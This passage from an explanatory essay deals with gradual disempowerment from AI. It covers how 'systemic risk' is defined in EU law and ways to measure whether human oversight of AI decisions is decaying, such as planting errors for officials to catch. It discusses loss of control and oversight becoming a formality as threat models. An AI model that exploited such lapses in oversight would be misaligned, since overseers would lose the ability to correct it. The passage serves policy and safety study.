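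The word "gradual" may also mislead, since it can suggest that there is plenty of time. The AI safety educator Rob Miles proposed "inexorable disempowerment" instead, but "inexorable" misleadingly implies that nobody can stop the process. Research on efficacy beliefs suggests that this could do more damage than implying there is plenty of time.

### "Systemic risk" in European law

A term may also take on a narrower meaning when it enters the law. "Systemic risk", which some writers use for structural risk, appears in two major European Union laws. The term was already familiar from finance, where the failure of one bank can bring down others, so its use in these laws isn't evidence that research on the structural risks of AI influenced them.

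The Digital Services Act of 2022 applies the term "systemic risk" to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must assess every year whether its design or use creates such risks, and reduce those it finds. The AI Act applies the term to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of a model in this group must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

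| Where the term appears | What "systemic risk" covers |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Harms from very large platforms, for example to elections, fundamental rights or children |
| AI Act | Large-scale harms specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Effects on labour markets and human autonomy |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Much the same as structural risk |

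These meanings conflict in places. The code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must consider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as a malfunction instead. An official who looked up "systemic risk" in both could get nearly opposite ideas of what it includes.

The AI Act's definition is broad enough to include harm to society as a whole, but it ties the risk to a particular kind of model, and the duties fall on each developer separately. Suppose ten companies each supply AI systems that replace officials in making 3 percent of the decisions in a country's ministries, for a total of 30 percent. Each company could truthfully report that its share is small and that if it withdrew, the ministries would buy from one of the other nine. The regulator could then receive ten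 honest assessments without learning that the total is 30 percent.

The Digital Services Act comes somewhat closer to structural risk, because it requires platforms to consider how their recommendation systems affect public debate. But each platform examines only its own service. If platforms promote outrage because they are all competing for attention, an assessment can describe one platform's contribution but can't change the competition. So the term in EU law covers some harms with structural causes, but leaves out most of the structure that causes them.

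By narrowing the term, lawmakers made the rules easier to enforce. A court can decide whether a company tested a model, and the European Commission can fine a company that did not. If "gradual disempowerment" entered the law in the same way, it might become a duty on each developer to show that people can control its models. Developers should do that anyway, but Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that people could lose influence over society even if every developer succeeded.

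### Trying to measure influence

A government that wanted to prevent gradual disempowerment would first need to know whether it was happening. Figures on AI use are the easiest to collect, but *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* explains why they can mislead. Programmers who use AI to write all their code may have lost control of their work or become able to build things they never could before, and the number of lines AI wrote would be the same in both cases. The post suggests also interviewing people who use AI in each field.

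Researchers also define power mathematically, roughly as how well an agent could achieve its goals, averaged over many goals it might have. By this definition, someone who owns a box with ten unlabelled buttons, each of which achieves a different one of ten goals, has complete power over those goals, since there is a button for each. But an owner who doesn't know which button is which and can press only one has a one in ten chance of getting the right result. A good measure would therefore have to include what people understand as well as the options they have.

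One way to do this is to ask whether people can predict what a system will do. An artist who has a particular picture in mind and can produce it has more control than one who types requests into an AI system and picks the best result. A commenter on the post cited the piano as a technology that gives people more power, because it lets them compose music they could never work out with their voices alone. People could also report how much control they feel they have, though they may not notice a slow decline.

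A more objective test would check whether human overseers catch errors. Suppose an office uses AI to recommend decisions on benefit claims, and officials have to approve each one. Researchers could slip in 50 recommendations with serious errors each year. Officials catch 40 of them in the first year but only 10 three years later, although they approve about 97 percent of all recommendations in both years. The test would show that human approval had become largely a formality, a change that would not appear in the approval rate. Airports already run a similar test, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to see whether screeners notice.

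The planted errors would have to stay equally hard to spot, or a fall in the number caught might only mean that the errors had become subtler. The test can also miss failures unrelated to attention. Another commenter pointed out that officials may notice a mistake but do nothing because they fear legal liability, or act too late to prevent harm. Researchers could account for this by also recording whether anyone corrected the decision.

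Modelling the process step by step could show what else to measure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sets out a sequence in which capable AI comes into wide use, replaces people in jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. A government can track employment and incomes, and could step in at the last stage even if it couldn't affect the earlier ones. However, the sequence covers only the economic part of the argument. In the earlier tax example, the state could pay every citizen a generous income and still begin to ignore what they want.

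None of these measures is yet a regular record of human influence, like those kept for employment or carbon dioxide. Without one, nobody could show that a policy against gradual disempowerment had worked. Starting one may be the most urgent step that Kulveit and colleagues suggested, because researchers can't go back later and plant errors in the decisions that officials are approving today. It is also one of the few steps that a single ministry could take without waiting for its rivals.
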